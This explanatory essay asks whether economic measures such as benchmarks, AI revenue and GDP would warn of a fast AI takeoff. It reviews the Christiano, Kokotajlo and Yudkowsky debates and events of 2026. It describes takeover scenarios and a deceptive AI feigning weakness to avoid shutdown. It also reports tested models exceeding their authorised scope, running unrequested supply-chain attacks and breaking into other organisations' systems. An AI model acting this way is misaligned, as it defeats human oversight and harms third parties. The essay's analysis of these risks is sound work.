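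Benchmark scores can also understate economic gains, because the ECI ignores speed and price. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the time per task also fell from about 75 minutes to 40. A business that waits for each result might value the time saved more than the higher score.

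### Which indicator to use

The best indicator depends on the question. The delays below are rough estimates of the time from a model's release to the first useful figures.

| Indicator | Typical delay | Main source of error | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | Days to weeks | Leaks, faulty questions, cheating and saturation | Is this model more capable than earlier ones? |
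| Paid-work benchmarks | Weeks to months | Tasks are tidier than real jobs, and judges don't bear the cost of mistakes | Can AI do this piece of work when someone hands it over? |
| Workplace trials | Several months to over a year | Keen users refuse to work without AI, and newer models replace the ones tested | How much does AI help these workers with these tasks? |
| AI companies' revenue | Weeks to a few months | Changes in price, competition and customers spending investors' money | Do customers find AI worth paying for? |
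| Records of companies that use AI | Weeks for activity, a year or more for finished products | Staff work towards targets, and the company changes in other ways | Does faster work lead to more finished products? |
| GDP and productivity | Years | Revisions, spending on data centres and causes unrelated to AI | Has AI changed how much the whole country produces? |

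## Capabilities that matter before output rises

A better AI model can take years to raise national output. This delay matters more to people watching for danger than to economists, who can wait for the figures. Some of those watching fear that AI systems will become able to act against human wishes without anyone being able to stop them, and they want warning. An AI that can break into computer networks or help design its own successor might be dangerous in a year when GDP grows by an ordinary 2%.

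Weak economic growth is evidence against powerful AI arriving soon only if AI's economic effects have to come first. People often find weak growth reassuring because they think AI would already be adding noticeably to world output if hugely powerful AI were less than five years away. In one version of this argument, someone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should also have seen nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025, but growth in 2025 was far below 8%.

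### Christiano's slow takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Paul Christiano's 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds" defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected output to double over eight years before it doubled in two.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
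|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly today's pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even a "slow" takeoff includes growth almost twice as fast as China's in its best decades. A fast takeoff would have few precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, looked for times when world output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around when farming began. Both cases are uncertain because estimates of output that long ago are sparse.

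Christiano expects visible economic effects before very powerful AI arrives, because such an AI will probably have a slightly weaker predecessor that people will also pay for. He expects an AI that could make the world economy grow 50% in a year to come before one that could make it grow 100%, probably years before. Investors have a reason to build the weaker system. If it's worth spending $10 billion on an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth spending $5 billion six months earlier on one that could transform it, and collecting the profits in between.

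He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. A system that is mediocre at this will come before one that is great at it, so research should speed up in visible steps. He also thinks big surprises mostly happen in neglected fields. The board game Go saw a sudden leap when DeepMind, a large laboratory, took over from small teams. But by the time AI is dangerous, he expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars and already made the easy improvements.

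Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate. Alexander explains that the speed matters because in a slow takeoff researchers can test weaker systems and governments have time to react, while in a fast one researchers have to prepare their safety methods in advance, without any trial and error on systems of that kind.

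### Growth and loss of control have separate delays

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that world output is a poor guide to how soon powerful AI will come and how fast it will take off. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come well before any disaster, for example on the day a company finishes training a system it can't control.

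Faster growth and loss of control are both effects of what AI can do. But they may need different abilities, and each takes its own time to follow:

date growth speeds up = date AI can speed it up + time to deploy the AI

date people lose control = date AI can take control + time it needs to do so

Suppose that in 2030 developers build AI that could double the world's growth rate, but firms need six years to put it to use. In 2033 developers build a system that can take control from people, and it needs only one year to do so. People lose control in 2034, two years before growth speeds up, even though the useful AI was built three years before the dangerous one.

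Kokotajlo gives several reasons why taking control might be quicker or easier than speeding up the whole economy. To speed up the economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, but a single system that costs $1 million a day might be worth running to advise a political faction. New products take time because they need tests, factories and customers, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. An AI might not even need to conquer anything, because its first opponents would be a small group of worried researchers. It might only have to persuade officials that its makers' safety method had worked, which plenty of respected people would already be telling them.

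Some of Kokotajlo's scenarios don't need an AI with goals of its own. Rival states might keep their best AI secret, so that it never reaches the market. People might use AI to spread persuasive falsehoods until the public could no longer reason well about AI risk, or somebody might use it to cause a catastrophe. He thought dozens of actors could already cause a catastrophe, but none could speed up world economic growth.

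He calls these arguments inconclusive and accepts that growth could speed up first. Having many scenarios also adds less support than it seems to, because several share the assumption that an AI could win a political or military struggle while still too new or too expensive to change the economy. But his main claim is only that the two dates are loosely connected, which holds if either could come first.

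### Two scenarios that Christiano's definition gets backwards

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the conditions people face before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give them warning, whether the AI systems are diverse, whether many people are worried, whether several developers are at a similar level, and whether the world is already changing in strange ways. He describes two futures that would be slow takeoffs by his definition or Christiano's, but not both.

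In the first scenario, firms take years to deploy useful AI. By the time anyone builds a system that could take control, people have seen weaker AI make a lot of money and cause smaller accidents. That system then needs little time to neutralise its opponents, and AI research accelerates sharply soon afterwards.

In the second scenario, a government partners with a leading technology company and takes over the country's largest computing centres. They build an AI that is about as capable as a person and costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to defeat its opponents, but too expensive and restricted to transform the economy quickly.

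| | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| Before people lose control | Years of warning and many developers | Little warning and one dominant project |
| World growth | Jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30% | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one |
| Takeoff by Christiano's definition | Fast | Slow |
| Takeoff by Kokotajlo's definition | Slow | Fast |

The second future shows a gap in the economic definition. Christiano's condition concerns the order of two periods of growth, and both could come after people have lost control. Anyone who wants to use the definition as a warning must also assume that growth will speed up before the danger.

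### European conquest before world growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is the spread of European empires. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. He thinks it was fairly clear by then which cultures would dominate the world, and that others could do little to change it. Yet the industrial revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and world growth took off only around 1850, more than three hundred years too late to warn the Aztecs.

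The example is weaker than it looks, because growth was already speeding up. On common estimates, world population grew by 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700. Britain's grew by 0.39% a year in the second period. These rates were high for the time, and someone who watched Britain closely might have noticed. Kokotajlo later accepted that the case supported him less than he had thought. Still, growth had accelerated very little by the time Cortés reached Mexico in 1519.

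### Objections and replies

One objection is that every indicator is imperfect, and world output is at least clearly defined and regularly measured. Kokotajlo replies that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. This is a good answer for a researcher thinking about risk, but it is less helpful to a government that has to decide in advance what would make it act.

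Another objection is that major commercial uses of AI will surely come before any loss of control, so their absence is some evidence that danger is far off. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks the market value of leading AI companies is a much better guide than world output, and in 2020 he wanted someone to explore that measure.

The best objection is that there are far more ways to be useful than to take over the world, so AI should find some of the useful ones first. Kokotajlo answers that a few useful abilities won't accelerate growth. Faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, though that figure is only a guess, and by then AI might also have automated enough of the dangerous tasks to take over. His answer is more convincing because AI is learning computer tasks first. Those include hacking, persuasion and AI research, while much of GDP depends on physical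 work.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Even without regulations, secrecy or hostile AI, economic growth could stay ordinary until late in a takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. While the AI part is small, it can grow extremely fast without changing total output much.

Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of world output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3%:

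| Year | AI's share of output at the end of the year | World growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 36% | 44% |
| 5 | 73% | 145% |

World output grows by 75% over the first four years and then more than doubles in the fifth. By Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff, although AI's part of the economy grows at a constant rate. The starting share is realistic, since the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.09% of world GDP. Fivefold annual growth for five years is much less realistic.

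For reasons like these, Tom Davidson used a different measure in his report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy: the share of cognitive tasks that AI could *readily* automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts as readily automatable if firms could profit from using AI for it and could reorganise around it within a year if they made that a priority, and if there is enough computing power to replace the people who do it now. Automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, because about half of a $100 trillion world economy goes to labour.

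In Davidson's simulations, the share of tasks AI could automate rises from 20% to 100% in a median of 2.9 years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than ten months and a one-in-ten chance of more than twelve years. Davidson thinks that by the end of this period AI could very likely disempower humanity if it tried. Economists may need about three years to confirm a two-percentage-point rise in US productivity growth, so in the median case they might confirm from national statistics that the takeoff had begun at about the time it ended. But nobody publishes the share of tasks AI could automate, and estimating it would require many tests and a good deal of judgement.

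### Yudkowsky's case for ordinary growth until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, goes further than Kokotajlo. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether growth would speed up at all before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

His first reason is that rules hold back the economy more than a lack of intelligence does. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. An AI that could build cheap houses would be blocked by the same laws that stop people from building them now. On this view, AI can transform output only once it is powerful enough to get around governments, and by then it is already dangerous.

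Christiano replied that there is plenty of room to improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and that it's unlikely every country would refuse to build them. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* draws the more modest lesson that if rules keep strong AI out of housing and medicine, researchers may still be able to use it for AI safety work, so we need a way to describe that period even if output doesn't rise.

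Yudkowsky's other main reason is that small improvements can cross a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and grows without limit if it leads to 1.001. He thinks AI that improves itself may behave the same way. His favourite example from biology is that humans worked out how to reach the Moon, while chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours, made no progress towards it. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, whereas developers select AI for usefulness and will make any easy improvement early.

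A deceptive AI could also hide that it was nearing a threshold. An AI that expected people to switch it off if they knew its abilities might pretend to be weaker until it could act without that risk. Output would then grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities allowed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would settle the matter. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, though this might come too late to help. He also guessed that OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, would start at less than $10 million a year in value and double annually, reaching at most about $320 million by 2026. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected, reasonably, that someone who makes no forecasts can't later claim that events proved him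 right.

Christiano's guess about programming tools was far too low. The software company that doubled its pull requests averaged $856 of usage a month per developer, and at that rate about a thousand developers would spend $10 million a year. But he was right that investors would invest heavily in AI well before it transformed the economy. World growth has stayed far below 10%, as Yudkowsky expected. Christiano should have expected the same from AI as limited as today's, so the growth figures aren't yet evidence for either view.

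### Capability that output missed in 2026

The events of 2026 provide a better test of Kokotajlo's claim that important capabilities can appear without much effect on output.

AI companies use their best models themselves. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced both figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

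GDP can hardly capture AI's contribution to a company's own research, because statisticians value that research at roughly what it costs. If a project takes $10 million of staff time, and a year later AI does an equally good one for $1 million, the statistics would show $9 million less investment. Output rises only if the company spends the savings on more research, or if the results eventually help it sell something.

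Companies also hold back some capabilities because they are dangerous. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An unreleased model brings in no revenue of its own. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

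The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Such an attack tampers with software that the victims then install themselves. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol carried out these unrequested attacks in 6.3% of runs. The increase reflects how readily the model attacks as well as how skilled it is, since a capable model that stayed within its task would score zero. A real attack of this kind would affect GDP mainly through disruption and extra spending on security.

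During the year, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

Kokotajlo was right that dangerous capabilities can advance while growth stays ordinary. The year's events fit the early part of the first future he described fairly well, with smaller failures, several strong developers and a lot of public concern. They don't confirm his more worrying suggestion that people could lose control before growth speeds up. People got these warnings from safety tests and incident reports, and would have learned almost nothing from the quarterly growth figures.

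### Why AI progress isn't yet feeding itself

The figures for internal use can make AI development sound more automated than it is. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development, even though Claude writes most of its code. Weak links, the steps that AI has not sped up much, could explain this. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model and AI cuts that to nothing, development speeds up by only 43%. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the total time, which includes the time researchers spend choosing experiments and waiting for results.

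*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models when this kind of progress would begin to sustain itself. AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. The strength of each feedback loop of this kind is the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

As an invented example, suppose a 10% improvement in AI makes research 5% more productive, and this leads to a further 4% improvement in AI. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, so the strength of the loop is their product, 0.4. The next rounds add 1.6%, then 0.64%, and the total gain levels off at about 17%. If the strength were 1.2, the rounds would add 10%, 12%, 14.4% and so on, and progress would keep accelerating.

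Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation that the loops are too weak today to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. Because the calculation is rough, it's better evidence about the present than about how many years remain before an acceleration.

Their model also bears on the dispute over thresholds. A feedback loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles an initial gain, a strength of 0.8 multiplies it by five, and a strength of 0.9 by ten. If the strength rises slowly towards 1, AI progress should therefore speed up noticeably before it becomes self-sustaining, as Christiano expects. If a single new model raises the strength from 0.5 to 1.1, there will be much less warning, as Yudkowsky fears.

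Even a visible acceleration in AI research might not affect output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, because AI could get better at the tests used in AI research without getting better at most paid work. The first signs would then appear in developers' own records and in AI research benchmarks. But narrow progress could stall before AI became much more powerful elsewhere, so it would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that a takeoff was approaching.

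### What economic data can still warn of

Some economic figures are still useful as warnings, especially those about AI companies themselves. Revenue is an early sign that customers find new models useful, though it misses models a company keeps for internal use. Data on how companies use their computing power could help reveal that use.

Suppose an AI company has 100 units of computing power, sells 60 to customers and uses 40 for research. A year later it has 150 units, sells 30 and uses 120 for research. At unchanged prices, its revenue has halved even though its research computing has tripled. This is the pattern to expect if a company decides that its best AI is worth more for research than for sale. Companies that publish accounts already report some of what they spend on research and on serving customers, so investors and regulators could look for this shift every quarter.

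Faster growth across the whole economy would be a much clearer warning, but it would come much later. If AI's part of the economy grows fivefold a year, world growth passes 10% in the third year and 40% in the fourth. A government that waited for a full year of 10% growth before starting to write safety rules would not get the first estimates of that growth until some months into the fourth year.
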